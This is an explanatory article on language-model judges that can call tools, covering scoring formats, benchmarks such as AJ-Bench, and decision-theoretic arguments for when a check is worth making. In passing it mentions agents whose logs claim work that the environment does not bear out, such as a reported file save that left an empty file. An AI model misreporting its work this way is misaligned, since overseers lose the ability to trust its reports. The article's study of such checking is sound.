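# When language-model judges skip available checks or call tools needlessly

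## What a language-model judge is and which tools it can call

A language-model judge is a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that scores, compares or accepts the output of another model. Its verdict is the final score, preference or accept/reject decision. Developers turned to such judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and they often disagree. Older automatic metrics, which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, are cheap but a poor guide to the quality of essays or chat replies, where two good answers may share few phrases. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of language-model judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, choose between pairs of chatbot answers and compared its choices with people's. GPT-4 agreed with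 people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

Many language-model judges can now run code, search the web or open files before giving a verdict. This makes two new errors possible. A judge can rely on impressions when an available check would have settled the question, or it can make tool calls that add nothing. Recognising either error requires knowing the judge's task and what its tools could access.

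### Uses and formats

The most familiar use of a judge is comparing models. The judge reads two chatbots' answers to the same questions, and the chatbot whose answers it prefers more often ranks higher. Judges also supply rewards in reinforcement learning, where they score a model's many attempts at a task and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. According to OpenAI's *Graders*, the company's fine-tuning service lets a second model assign these scores, from 0 to 1, but the company is retiring the service. Judges can also help choose which answer a user sees. In a method called best-of-N, a system generates several answers to one question and returns the one the judge rates highest.

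A judge's mistakes have different effects in these settings. One wrong preference barely changes a ranking built on thousands of comparisons, but if a judge that supplies rewards is wrong in a consistent direction, the model in training will learn its error.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe three formats in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*. Here $s(p, r)$ is the score a judge gives response $r$ on prompt $p$.

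- **Pointwise:** the judge sees one response and returns the number $s(p, r)$.
- **Pairwise:** the judge sees responses $r_a$ and $r_b$ and picks the one with the higher score.
- **Listwise:** the judge sees more than two responses and returns the index $i$ for which $s(p, r_i)$ is largest.

An accept/reject verdict is a pointwise score with two possible values. It is the usual format for judging agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating software.

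Pairwise judging requires many more comparisons as candidates are added, since ten candidates make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. It is also prone to position bias. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 two very similar answers and then swapped their order, its verdict stayed the same only 65% of the time. This was a hard test, because people could not always tell those answers apart either. To counter the bias, they asked twice, once in each order, and recorded a win only if both verdicts matched. Pointwise scoring doesn't require pairs, but it can miss small differences between answers, and the scores may drift when the judge model changes.

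### Judging from a fixed record and judging with tools

A fixed-context judge sees only the material its operator supplies. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write it as a single function:

$$\hat{y} = J_{\text{LLM}}(x, C)$$

Here $x$ is the item being judged, such as an answer or the log of an agent's actions. $C$ is the accompanying context, which includes the grading criteria and perhaps a reference solution, examples, or both. $J_{\text{LLM}}$ is the language model, and $\hat{y}$ is its verdict.

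The contents of $C$ can greatly affect the judge's accuracy. In the 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 judged answers to ten mathematics questions, each in both orders, and called a wrong answer correct in 14 of 20 trials. A prompt that asked it to reason step by step cut the failures to 6, and a reference solution cut them to 3. In at least one of the failures, GPT-4 could solve the problem when asked separately, but the wrong answers in its context misled it.

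But no operator can put everything into $C$. You et al. describe two kinds of evidence that may be missing. The first is the state of the world outside the text. For example, an agent may log that it saved a file when the file is empty. The second is facts outside the judge's parametric knowledge, which is whatever a model can recall or work out without tools. An example is whether a stated drug dose matches the current prescribing information.

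A tool-using judge can go and look. In the survey's notation it runs a loop:

1. Choose an action: $a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t)$
2. Carry it out and observe the result: $o_t = \Omega(a_t)$
3. Update the state and go back to the first step: $s_{t+1} = u(s_t, a_t, o_t)$
4. Once the loop has stopped, give the verdict: $\hat{y} = g(s_T)$

The subscript $t$ counts steps. The state $s_t$ is the information the judge has at step $t$, and $s_0$ contains only the answer and its initial context. The policy $\pi$ is the rule for choosing the next action $a_t$ from the current state. The symbol $\sim$ means "drawn from", since a language model's choices are partly random. $\Omega$ is whatever executes the action, such as a Python interpreter, a search engine or a file system, and $o_t$ is the observation it returns. The function $u$ combines the state, the action and the observation into a new state.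 The loop stops at step $T$, and $g$ turns the final state into a verdict. In the judge that Xu and colleagues built, the action is a block of Python, $\Omega$ is the interpreter, and $u$ appends the code and its output to the transcript.

The notation does not specify who controls $\pi$ and $T$. A programmer can fix both in advance, so that every case gets the same checks, or the model can decide what to inspect and when to stop. The survey's category also includes groups of models that criticise one another's reasoning without consulting anything outside the text. Such a group does not count as a tool-using judge when the question is whether checks were skipped or needless.

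Giving a judge tools does not always improve its verdicts. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges could tell if a recording of a person doing a computer task fulfilled an instruction. The recordings had a median length of 121 steps. For the negative cases, the researchers paired a recording with the instruction for a closely related task, so the work looked competent but got some detail wrong. Some judges received the whole recording at once, and others used tools to pick out screenshots and log entries. On the harder items, tools raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, from 68.6% to 80.9%. They lowered the score of Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model with public weights, from 77.6% to 70.4%. Qwen's score fell mostly because it rejected more good work. Its accuracy on successes dropped from 93.8% to 75.3%,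 while its accuracy on failures rose only about four points. The two setups also differed in how screenshots reached the model, so tool access may not explain all of either change.

### What the tools can settle

You et al. classified the tools in 34 published judging systems. Seventeen systems could execute code, 13 could search the web, and eight could search a fixed collection or table. Seven called a separate vision model, five used a dedicated mathematical solver, and two could operate a graphical interface.

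Code execution is the most decisive of these tools where it applies. It settles questions of arithmetic, counts and format, and it can show that a program fails on a given input. It is weaker at showing that a program is correct, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave their judge a code interpreter that could write and run extra unit tests for each answer. They built a separate tool for mathematics after preliminary trials suggested that the general code interpreter did not transfer well to it.

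A judge can use web search to check factual claims, but the results may not settle them conclusively. The fact-checking tool of Findeis and colleagues splits a long answer into single claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, and searches the web for support. A language model still has to decide whether the results support the claim, and the procedure doesn't test whether the web pages are correct. This may hardly matter for a well-documented fact. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes the trace of a judge checking whether the film *The Beekeeper* opened in the United States and mainland China on the same day. The judge opened the film's Wikipedia entry and two pages of a box-office database, found 12 January 2024 for both countries, and accepted the claim.

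Judges can also inspect files and databases to check what an agent left behind. *AJ-Bench* replays an agent's recorded actions to rebuild the final state of its workspace, then lets the judge explore it with 14 tools for file systems and 9 for databases. In one task, an agent had to collect every 2024 date from a folder into a file called timeline.txt. The judge confirmed that the file existed, read it, opened some of the source documents and compared dates. A judge can confirm that the file exists with one call, but checking that the list is complete takes much longer because a missed date could be in any document in the folder.

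Checking the state of the environment can also reveal harms that the agent's log doesn't show. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) describe an agent that emails a slide deck to the group its user named. The log looks routine, but a query of the group's membership reveals an address outside the company. They then compared a judge that read only the agent's log with one that had only read-only tools for inspecting the environment, running both on DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 models. Of 127 real harms on which both judges ruled, the inspecting judge alone caught 33 and the log-reading judge alone caught 10. Inspection can miss harms that consist of obeying a bad instruction and leave no trace in the environment. In one case, the inspecting judge also could not tell a deleted file from one that had never been there.

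Screen tools matter when the product is visual or the task runs through a graphical interface. In one *AgentHorizon* recording, a person making a logo that should contain a triangle drew a pentagon instead, then recoloured and exported it exactly as instructed. A judge can find the mistake only by looking at the canvas. The GPT-5.5 judge in *WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use computers, opens the finished files, views rendered images one at a time and reviews the agent's steps. A screen tool may return a screenshot or an accessibility tree, a text list of the elements on the screen. Shi and colleagues found that screenshots alone worked best for Word documents, while screenshots and accessibility trees together worked best for Excel.

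All these tools have an advantage over the agent's own account because the agent did not write their output. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images and tools, instructs its judge to treat tool results and database changes as trusted evidence, but not an agent's announcement that it has finished.

### Counting letters: a worked example

Xu and colleagues give a short example in which the judge must say which of two responses is better. The prompt asks for a letter to a friend who has recently moved away. It must be in English and entirely in capitals, and the letter O must appear at least 40 times. Response A meets all these requirements. Response B has plenty of Os but contains lower-case fragments such as "remember".

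Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, judged from the text alone. It said both letters were fully capitalised, though B is not, and then counted the Os line by line. It found one O in "MY DEAREST FRIEND", which has none, and two in a sentence that has five. The counts it printed for A add up to 26, but it gave the total as 23. For B it reported 20. It decided that both letters fell short of 40 and chose B, reasoning that B had more Os than A even though its own total for B was lower.

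The other judge could run Python. Its code amounted to this:

```python
for letter in (response_a, response_b):
    print(letter.count("O"), letter == letter.upper())
```

The interpreter returned 58 and True for A, 60 and False for B. Both letters pass the count, only A passes the capitals test, and the judge chose A. (It was built on the same Qwen3-8B, which Xu and colleagues had trained by reinforcement to write and use such code, so the comparison shows more than the bare effect of an interpreter.)

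In this case, the text-only judge had every letter it needed but no reliable way to count them. Language models are bad at counting characters because they process text in chunks of several letters. The case therefore doesn't fit either kind of missing evidence very well, and it shows that a tool can be useful even when the record is complete.

The text-only judge did not skip a check, though, because it had no interpreter to call. Its verdict was bad, but it was up to whoever set up the judge to fix that. If the same model had been able to run Python and had still counted without it, the fault would have been in the model's choice, which is a different failure and needs different remedies.

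### Scoring the judge

Researchers need reference labels to tell whether a judge is right, and they mostly report one of two scores against them. Agreement is the share of cases in which the verdict matches the label, which for pairwise judging is ordinary accuracy. A judge that guesses between two answers agrees about 50% of the time, and Zheng and colleagues put random agreement at 33% when a tie is a third option. Some researchers prefer Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, but Findeis and colleagues used plain agreement because it is easier to read and to compare with earlier results.

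The labels may also be unreliable. Findeis and colleagues made one set by inserting factual errors into one of two answers, so the right choice was known. Excluding ties, their human annotators picked it only 77% of the time. Some labels in *AJ-Bench* come from a majority vote of six language models.

The other score, F1, suits accept/reject verdicts. It combines precision, the share of accepted cases that deserved acceptance, with recall, the share of deserving cases that the judge accepted:

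$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In *AJ-Bench*, GPT-5 mini at its low reasoning setting judged whether agents had edited PowerPoint slides correctly. Without tools, its precision was 69.8% and its recall 33.3%, for an F1 of about 0.45. With tools, precision rose to 81.9% and recall to 71.4%, for an F1 of about 0.76. Nearly all of the improvement came from the judge accepting correct work that it had rejected without tools.

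Setia and colleagues point out that F1 ignores correct rejections. Suppose a share $\pi$ of the cases are positive (this $\pi$ is unrelated to the policy above). A judge that accepts everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of $\pi$, so its F1 is $2\pi/(1+\pi)$. The published error rates imply that about half of the PowerPoint cases were successes, so accepting all of them would have scored 0.67. The judge without tools scored only 0.45, yet it correctly rejected about 86% of the failures, and its balanced accuracy works out at roughly 60%, against 50% for accepting everything.

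## When a check is worth making

Accuracy scores don't show whether a judge should have used its tools, because a judge can be right without checking or wrong after making every sensible check. To evaluate its behavior, we need to know what the tools could have settled and how likely the judge was to be right without them.

### What the tools could settle

A claim's checkability is how far the available tools could settle it, from decisively to not at all. For example, a judge that can open a file can decisively check the claim "The file has 40 lines", but a judge that can't open the file can't check the claim at all.

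How difficult a requirement is to judge also doesn't determine whether code can check it. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026), which looks at systems that hold AI agents to written rules, contrasts two requirements. A few lines of code can settle whether a firm kept its logs for 24 months, but no code can settle whether a disclosure was "adequate". This is true even if the logs are tedious to check and the disclosure's adequacy is obvious to any reader. A rule can mix both kinds of requirement. If a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, two timestamps settle whether it met the deadline, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" takes judgement. Using a language model to check the deadline wastes a model call, but using code to check "material" is worse, because the code will clear any disclosure that mentions a conflict.

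It makes sense to split an answer into claims before deciding which ones can be checked. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) uses a prompt to sort single statements into verifiable, ambiguous and unverifiable. A verifiable statement must be specific and self-contained enough for a researcher to confirm or refute it from credible sources. A factual-sounding statement such as "The policy reduced crime" would count as ambiguous because it doesn't specify the policy, place or period.

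*One note in three* (2026), an audit of AI medical scribes, shows how much the rate of confirmed errors can depend on the kind of claim being checked. A verification panel confirmed 37 of 115 suspected errors in doses or measured values (32.2%). For the three kinds of error that needed a normative judgement, such as whether an omission mattered, the rate was only a fifth to a seventh of that. Some of those suspicions were presumably wrong, and others may have been right but impossible to prove from the text.

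Models often disagree about whether something can be checked. Rhodes asked four of them (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B) whether a fixed procedure could settle each of several hundred conditions. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with Cohen's kappa between 0.92 and 0.99. On conditions drawn from the EU AI Act and American financial guidance, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. These models were classifying rules rather than judging answers, but a tool-using judge must make the same classification before choosing a tool.

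A check can seem useful but only return the agent's own claim. Rhodes gives the example of a rule that an agent must not set a field called customer_consent_logged to true without explicit consent. The agent writes that field, so looking it up shows only what the agent recorded, not whether the customer consented.

### Skipped checks, needless calls and their lookalikes

A skipped check is one that was available and worth making, but that the judge did not make. A needless call is a tool call whose chance of improving the verdict is too small to justify the resources it would use. Both definitions apply to the case as it stood before any call, so a check isn't needless just because it confirmed the judge's first impression.

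Three other failures look similar. The first is a missing tool, as with the letter-counting judge that had no Python interpreter. The second is a misread result. A judge may run a program's tests, see one fail, and accept the program anyway, and more checking won't fix that. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) separates errors of judgement from errors in retrieving evidence and in controlling the search. The third is bad luck. A check that is right 95% of the time misleads in one case out of 20, and a judge that sensibly relied on it is not at fault when it does.

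### The value of one check

Suppose a verdict is either accept or reject, and without tools the judge is right with probability $p$. A check also returns accept or reject. The check is symmetric, meaning that it is right with probability $q$ whichever answer is true. Assume that $p$ and $q are both at least one half and that the judge and the check err independently.

When the two agree, the judge has no reason to change its verdict. When they disagree, it can keep its verdict or switch. The probability that they disagree and the judge is right is $p(1-q)$, and the probability that they disagree and the check is right is $(1-p)q$. Switching is better exactly when $q$ is larger than $p$, so the best accuracy the judge can reach is

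$$pq + \max\{p(1-q),\ (1-p)q\} = \max(p, q).$$

The check therefore adds $\max(0,\ q-p)$ to accuracy. If a wrong verdict costs $S$ and the check costs $c$, the check is worth making when

$$S \times \max(0,\ q-p) > c.$$

Take $p = 0.70$ and $q = 0.95$. In 1,000 cases, the expected counts are:

| | Check right | Check wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge right** | 665 | 35 |
| **Judge wrong** | 285 | 15 |

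Alone, the judge gets 700 of 1,000 cases right. If it switches its verdict whenever the check disagrees, it gets 950 right. If a wrong verdict costs $2, the check is worth up to 50 cents per case, even though it agrees with the judge in 680 cases and leaves those verdicts unchanged.

If $p = 0.97$ and the check stays the same, the gain is zero. When the judge and the check disagree, the judge is right 63% of the time, so it should keep its verdict, and a check that can't change the verdict isn't worth making. If the judge always adopts the tool's result, its accuracy drops from 97% without the tool to 95%.

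The most damaging mistake comes from confusing these two judges. A judge that is right 70% of the time but estimates its accuracy at 97% will skip the check because it appears to offer no gain, giving up 25 points of accuracy. Forcing the judge to make the check may not help. If the check contradicts its answer, the judge will still estimate a 63% chance that it is right, when the true figure is 11% (35 of 320), and a judge that acts on that estimate will overrule the check.

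Applying the formula to a judge's average accuracy can miss cases where a check would help. Suppose a judge is right 99% of the time on 95% of its cases and 59% of the time on the rest. Its average is 97%, so using a 95% accurate tool's answer for every case would lower its accuracy. Using the tool only for the hard 5% would raise it to 98.8%. This only works if the judge can tell which cases are hard, which is the problem of estimating confidence.

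Two checks can also improve a judge's accuracy together when neither would alone. Suppose the judge that is right 97% of the time can make two independent checks, each right 95% of the time. It should change its verdict only when both contradict it, which raises its accuracy to about 99.5%. Running the same deterministic check twice would not help, because the second result would always match the first.

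The stakes can matter as much as the probabilities. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act on stored facts, such as a shipping address saved 60 days ago. An agent can reasonably use that address unchecked to send routine documents, but before shipping something valuable it should confirm the address, and decline to ship if it can't. A judge that can pass a case to a person has a similar alternative to deciding the case itself.

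Their formulas show that a check can be useless when the stakes are very high as well as when they are low. Suppose a judge is 70% sure that a piece of work is good and has a check that is right 95% of the time. Running the check carries no penalty, while asking a person carries a penalty of one unit. The check is useful only if the penalty for accepting bad work is between about 1.1 and 45 units. Below that range, accepting the work has a lower expected penalty than asking the person, even after a failed check. Above it, the judge should go straight to the person, because work that passes the check still has a 2.2% chance of being bad, which is enough risk to justify asking.

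Wang and colleagues also point out an easy mistake in programming such a rule, which is to score a check by how much it lowers the risk of the planned action. A system that did this would never make a check, because that risk, averaged over the check's possible results, stays the same. In the example, the chance of bad work is 2.2% after a pass and 89% after a fail, and weighting these by how often each happens gives the original 30%. All of a check's value comes from changing what the judge does next. Their own system, which uses the correct score, spent 33.9% less on checks than a fixed policy with the same inputs, and neither let a harmful action through in their main test.

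### Free evidence and the ideal reasoner

The 97% judge loses two points because it accepts the tool's result without weighing it properly. If it had weighed the result properly, it would have lost only the resources spent on the call. This is an instance of a theorem the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967, that free evidence never lowers an ideal reasoner's expected utility, which is the value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

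Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives a compact version of the proof. Let $a$ stand for a possible verdict, $e_k$ for a possible result of the check, and $EU(a \mid e_k)$ for the expected utility of that verdict given that result. Then

$$\max_a \sum_k P(e_k)\,EU(a \mid e_k) \;\le\; \sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_a EU(a \mid e_k).$$

On the left, the reasoner decides now and must pick one verdict for every possible result. On the right, it waits for the result and then picks the best verdict. The right side can't be smaller, because a reasoner that waits can still give the same verdict whatever it sees. With utility 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the two sides are 0.70 and 0.95 in the first example above, and both are 0.97 in the second.

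Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, state the theorem's assumptions. "Free" means that looking takes no money or time and forgoes no other opportunities. Looking must not affect anything that the success of the options depends on. The reasoner must revise its probabilities by Bayes' rule and then choose the best option. Even then, the theorem guarantees a better result only on average, because a particular piece of evidence can mislead.

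Real judges don't meet these conditions. Tool calls take time, and their output takes up room in the judge's context. A judge that runs a submitted script may change the files it was about to inspect. Most importantly, language models don't reliably update as Bayes' rule requires. Ahmed and Salow cite work by the economist John Geanakoplos on how free information can leave imperfect reasoners worse off. The causes he lists include forgetfulness, wishful thinking and taking signals at face value, as a judge does when it defers to a weaker tool.

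The evidence of such losses comes from models that solve problems, not from judges. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave models school mathematics questions that they could mostly answer without tools. When the models could use tools, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 95.0% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 98.0% to 86.5%. The comparison probably overstates the drop somewhat, because the researchers seem to have used the same tool-free runs to pick the easy questions and to set the baseline, so lucky runs would inflate the baseline.

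A tool can do harm even when the model doesn't call it. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested models on questions they could answer from memory, while offering them a related tool they didn't need. Across six models, the share of questions answered fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. Good's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it compares looking with not looking and assumes that the same reasoner does both.

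Ahmed and Salow argue that free evidence can hurt even a careful reasoner if the observations are blurred. They imagine a clock with one hand and 60 unmarked positions, which an observer can read only to within one position. If the hand points at 53, the observer can tell only that it points at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so an observer betting on whether the position is odd or even bets on "even" and loses. The same thing happens at every position, so the observer would do better not to look. This description of the observer's evidence is disputed. A reasoner who gave the middle position enough weight would bet correctly.

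### Counting both errors

The number of tool calls is a poor measure of how well a judge uses its tools. The table below gives invented counts for two judges, A and B, that each made 40 checks while ruling on the same 100 cases.

| | Check made | Check not made |
|---|---|---|
| **Check needed** | A: 38, B: 18 | A: 22, B: 2 |
| **Check not needed** | A: 2, B: 22 | A: 38, B: 58 |

"Needed" here means worth making, by the rule derived above. The two error rates are

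$$\text{skip rate} = \frac{\text{needed checks not made}}{\text{all needed checks}}, \qquad \text{needless rate} = \frac{\text{calls not needed}}{\text{all calls}}.$$

Judge A skipped 22 of the 60 checks it needed (37%), and only 5% of its calls were needless. Judge B skipped 10% of the checks it needed, but 55% of its calls were needless. Telling both judges to use tools more would help A but make B worse.

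The two judges need different numbers of checks on the same cases because A knows less, and the example depends on that difference. In any such table, skipped checks minus needless calls equals needed checks minus calls made. So if A and B had needed the same number of checks and made the same number of calls, whichever skipped more would also have made more needless calls.

Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, though their models were solving arithmetic problems rather than judging. On 4,000 problems, Qwen3-4B called a calculator 734 times and Llama-3.1-8B called it 754 times, but Qwen missed 581 needed calls and Llama missed 1,204. Much of the difference in missed calls arose because Llama needed help on almost twice as many problems. Qwen missed 70% of the calls it needed, and Llama missed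 74%.

The table records what a judge did but not why. Needless calls may have causes other than a poor estimate of what the tool can offer. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that question-answering agents rarely stopped searching after they had themselves judged the results useless, so a better estimate may not be enough to stop such an agent from making needless calls.

### Overuse as "could have answered alone"

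Many researchers define overuse without mentioning the value of a check. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *SMART*, count a tool call as overuse if the model could have completed the task from its parametric knowledge. If $\alpha$ is the share of questions a model answers correctly without tools, and $\beta$ is the share of those on which it calls a tool anyway, their overuse rate is

$$O = \alpha \times \beta.$$

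This is easy to measure, but it counts a lucky guess as knowledge. The judge that is right 70% of the time gains 25 points of accuracy by checking every case with the 95% tool, and every call is worth making if calls use few resources. But the formula gives $\alpha = 0.70$ and $\beta = 1$, so the overuse rate is 70%. The problem is worse for judges than for models answering open questions, because a judge choosing between two answers would be right half the time by guessing.

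Cheng and colleagues guard against lucky answers by running each question ten times without tools and counting it as needing no tool only if the model is right every time. A model that is right 70% of the time on a question passes this test less than 3% of the time. But a model that is right 97% of the time still fails the test about 26% of the time, and the question then counts as needing a tool even if the only tool available is less reliable than the model.

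Both definitions leave out the quality of the tool. Zeng and colleagues partly account for it by also counting a call as overuse if it yields no new information. They distinguish redundant use, where the model already had the knowledge, from irrelevant use, where the tool has nothing to do with the question. *AdaVDR* (2026), on agents that research questions about videos, tests each call separately. It counts a call as necessary if it retrieved useful information that the model can't recover when the call is skipped.

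Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, come closest to measuring the value of a check. They separate need (can the model do well enough alone?), utility (does the tool improve the result?) and affordability (is the improvement worth the cost?). GPT-OSS-120B needed help describing 350 of 500 entities, but web search improved the factuality of only 154 of those descriptions. Search also made 48 of the 150 descriptions that were already good worse.

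Wu and colleagues measure utility by running the model with and without the tool and comparing the scores, so it can only be known afterwards. On the same task, GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search and 0.86 with it, but choosing the better result for each entity would have given 0.94. Some of that gap must be luck, since the better of two noisy results is higher on average than either one alone. They present 0.94 as an upper bound, not as a score a model could achieve by deciding in advance when to search. *ToolGate* (2026), which treats tool calls as a value-of-information problem, notes that a single run can't reveal a call's exact value because it doesn't show what would have happened without the call.

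Testing whether a judge could have answered without the tool is a reasonable first screen for redundant calls if the test uses repeated runs, but it can't show that a particular call was needless.

### Hard cases

No tool can settle which of two poems is better, so searching for an answer is an irrelevant call. But a matter of taste often has checkable parts, such as a word limit or a quotation, and the judge may wrongly base its whole verdict on them. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) tested programmatic checks in several fields and found that, outside code and mathematics, they applied to only a small share of items. Most press releases, for instance, contain no figure that a company filing can confirm. For patents, structural checks predicted the labels with a score of 0.702 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the number of patent claims that happened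 to be in the researchers' file scored 0.721 on its own.

A judge can still check code that arrives without tests if it can write its own, but a failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one. Suppose 70% of submitted programs are correct, and the judge's tests pass every correct program and catch 60% of the faulty ones. Accepting everything is right 70% of the time, and accepting only what passes is right 88% of the time. If only 30% of programs are correct, the judge would reject everything by default and again be right 70% of the time. The same tests would then raise its accuracy only to 72%, because faulty programs that pass are almost as common as correct ones.

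A judge's confidence is a poor guide for claims about recent events, because its knowledge stops at some date and it may be quite sure of something that has since changed. Qian and colleagues distinguish slow-changing facts, which a model can recall, from fast-changing ones such as Apple's newest chip, which it should look up. In the first hours after an event, though, a search may not help much, because reports are often wrong and copied from one another. A search a week later may settle the matter, but until then the judge may do better to say that the claim is still open.

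The hardest case is a tool that shares the judge's errors, such as a second language model trained on similar data. Suppose judge and tool are each right 70% of the time. If they err independently, their agreement raises the chance that they are right to 84%. If they make exactly the same errors, it stays at 70%, and a judge that assumes independence will only become more confident. Rhodes found both patterns. When all four models said that a fixed check could settle a condition, they were right 97% of the time on regulatory text, where their biases ran in opposite directions. On one credit agent's rules they leaned the same way, and the figure was 83%. (Models supplied the reference labels for the regulatory text, so that figure may itself be too high.)

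Rhodes then tried to validate automatic checks by comparing them with a reference judge, but this also failed. Checks that agreed with the judge in one set of cases also agreed with it in another, but they were not consistently more likely to test conditions that code could really settle. When a judge is choosing a tool, the tool's high agreement with the judge's own past verdicts is therefore weak evidence that the tool is accurate.

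### Correct verdicts that nobody can audit

So far a check has been valuable only if it might change the verdict. Some researchers want more from it, and their concern supports an argument that a correct verdict can still be at fault if the judge didn't check:

1. People who rely on a verdict need some way to find out whether it deserves their trust.
2. An unchecked verdict gives them only a score, and perhaps an explanation written by the same model.
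3. A check leaves evidence that someone else can inspect or repeat.
4. A check was available, and the evidence would have been worth its cost.
5. So a judge that skipped the check let those people down, even if its verdict was right.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some support for the second premise. In it, a text-reading judge running on GPT-5.6 Luna scored 180 attempts at computer tasks. The judge gave 139 of them scores between 0.45 and 0.55, and the median gap between the top two scores for a task was 0.049. A user who sees scores of 0.52 and 0.48 can tell which attempt the judge preferred, but not why.

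Their alternative produces a certificate that lists each task requirement, the check made for it and what the check found, with "not verified" where no reliable check was available. Language models propose and run the checks, but an ordinary program computes the verdict from the results. On 36 tasks with both good and bad attempts, this method picked a good attempt on 30, compared with 24 for the text-reading judge using the same model. The scoring rule may have helped, because a method got credit if any of its tied top choices was good, and certificates produce coarse ranks that tie easily.

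One objection to the third premise is that orderly evidence can still be wrong. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a missed requirement or an unsuitable check can still produce an incorrect certificate. *PRIME* (2026) describes a review agent that records its evidence in a ledger, so that anyone with the ledger and the review rules can check a report without trusting the agent. But this confirms only that the recorded evidence satisfies the rules, so a report will pass even if the observations or the rules are wrong. The record does give an auditor somewhere to look for the mistake, which supports a weaker form of the premise.

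The second premise is also open to challenge, because an auditor can run the check later if the answer and the files still exist, even if the judge skipped it. This is true of arithmetic or a saved program, but less so of a web page that changes or a temporary workspace that the operator deletes after the run. Where rechecking is possible, it moves the work from the judge to the auditor, who may have thousands of verdicts to review.

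The objection to the fourth premise seems stronger. Taken without limits, the argument would require a check on every verdict, however obvious. The natural repair is to give the record a value of its own, $v$, so that a check is worth making when

$$S \times \max(0,\ q-p) + v > c.$$

A check that doesn't improve accuracy can then still be worthwhile, provided the judge doesn't accept its result uncritically. But $v$ will often be small. Someone who only wants to know how reliable a judge is can check a random sample of its verdicts. If the judge is right 97% of the time, 400 reliably checked verdicts are enough to estimate its accuracy to within about two percentage points, even if it has issued many thousands.

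A sample doesn't help someone who needs the grounds for one particular verdict, such as a person whose application a judge has rejected. The argument holds in such cases, as long as the claim was checkable. The system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* applies a version of it to every claim. To rule that a claim is supported or refuted, its judge must cite at least one passage that it rated the same way with confidence of 0.6 or more. Otherwise a program replaces the verdict with "not enough information", even if the verdict was correct.

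## Verdicts given without an available check

A judge may lack decisive evidence because it has no tool that could supply it, doesn't use the tool it has, or stops using it too soon. Most published comparisons give tools to one judge and withhold them from another, so they measure how much worse a judge does without tools. This difference is roughly what a judge would lose by never using its tools, but it doesn't show how often judges with tools ignore them.

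### The same model with and without tools

Mingchen Zhuge and colleagues proposed using one agent to evaluate another in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024), and tested the idea on software development tasks. Their judge could store its findings for later steps, but You and colleagues concluded from the paper's own tests that this memory helped little and may have carried errors forward. Shi and colleagues considered the early tests of such judges too small and too focused on code to show how well the judges work on other tasks, so they built *AJ-Bench*, a broader benchmark.

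*AJ-Bench* has 155 tasks and 516 trajectories, which are records of an agent's attempt at a task, each labeled a success or a failure. The tasks cover web search (61 tasks, 183 trajectories), files and databases (42 tasks, 229 trajectories), and office software operated through its graphical interface (52 tasks, 104 trajectories). A judge without tools gets only the task and the trajectory, while a judge with tools can also browse the web or explore a rebuilt copy of the agent's workspace.

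In one example, an agent answered that the latest version of a technical report came out on 9 August 2025. The judge without tools replied that it couldn't confirm the date, while the judge with a browser opened the report's page, found the date 19 September 2025, and rejected the answer.

The table gives F1 scores, multiplied by 100 and averaged over three runs, for GPT-5 mini at its low reasoning setting and for the open model DeepSeek-V3.2. In this benchmark, "deep" search tasks need several steps of research, and "wide" ones need many items of information.

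| | Trajectories | GPT-5 mini, no tools | GPT-5 mini, tools | DeepSeek, no tools | DeepSeek, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide search | 27 | 60.8 | 65.9 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Deep search | 156 | 68.4 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 82.1 |
| Files | 129 | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Databases | 100 | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| Slides | 42 | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Word | 24 | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
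| Excel | 38 | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| **Average** | 516 | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

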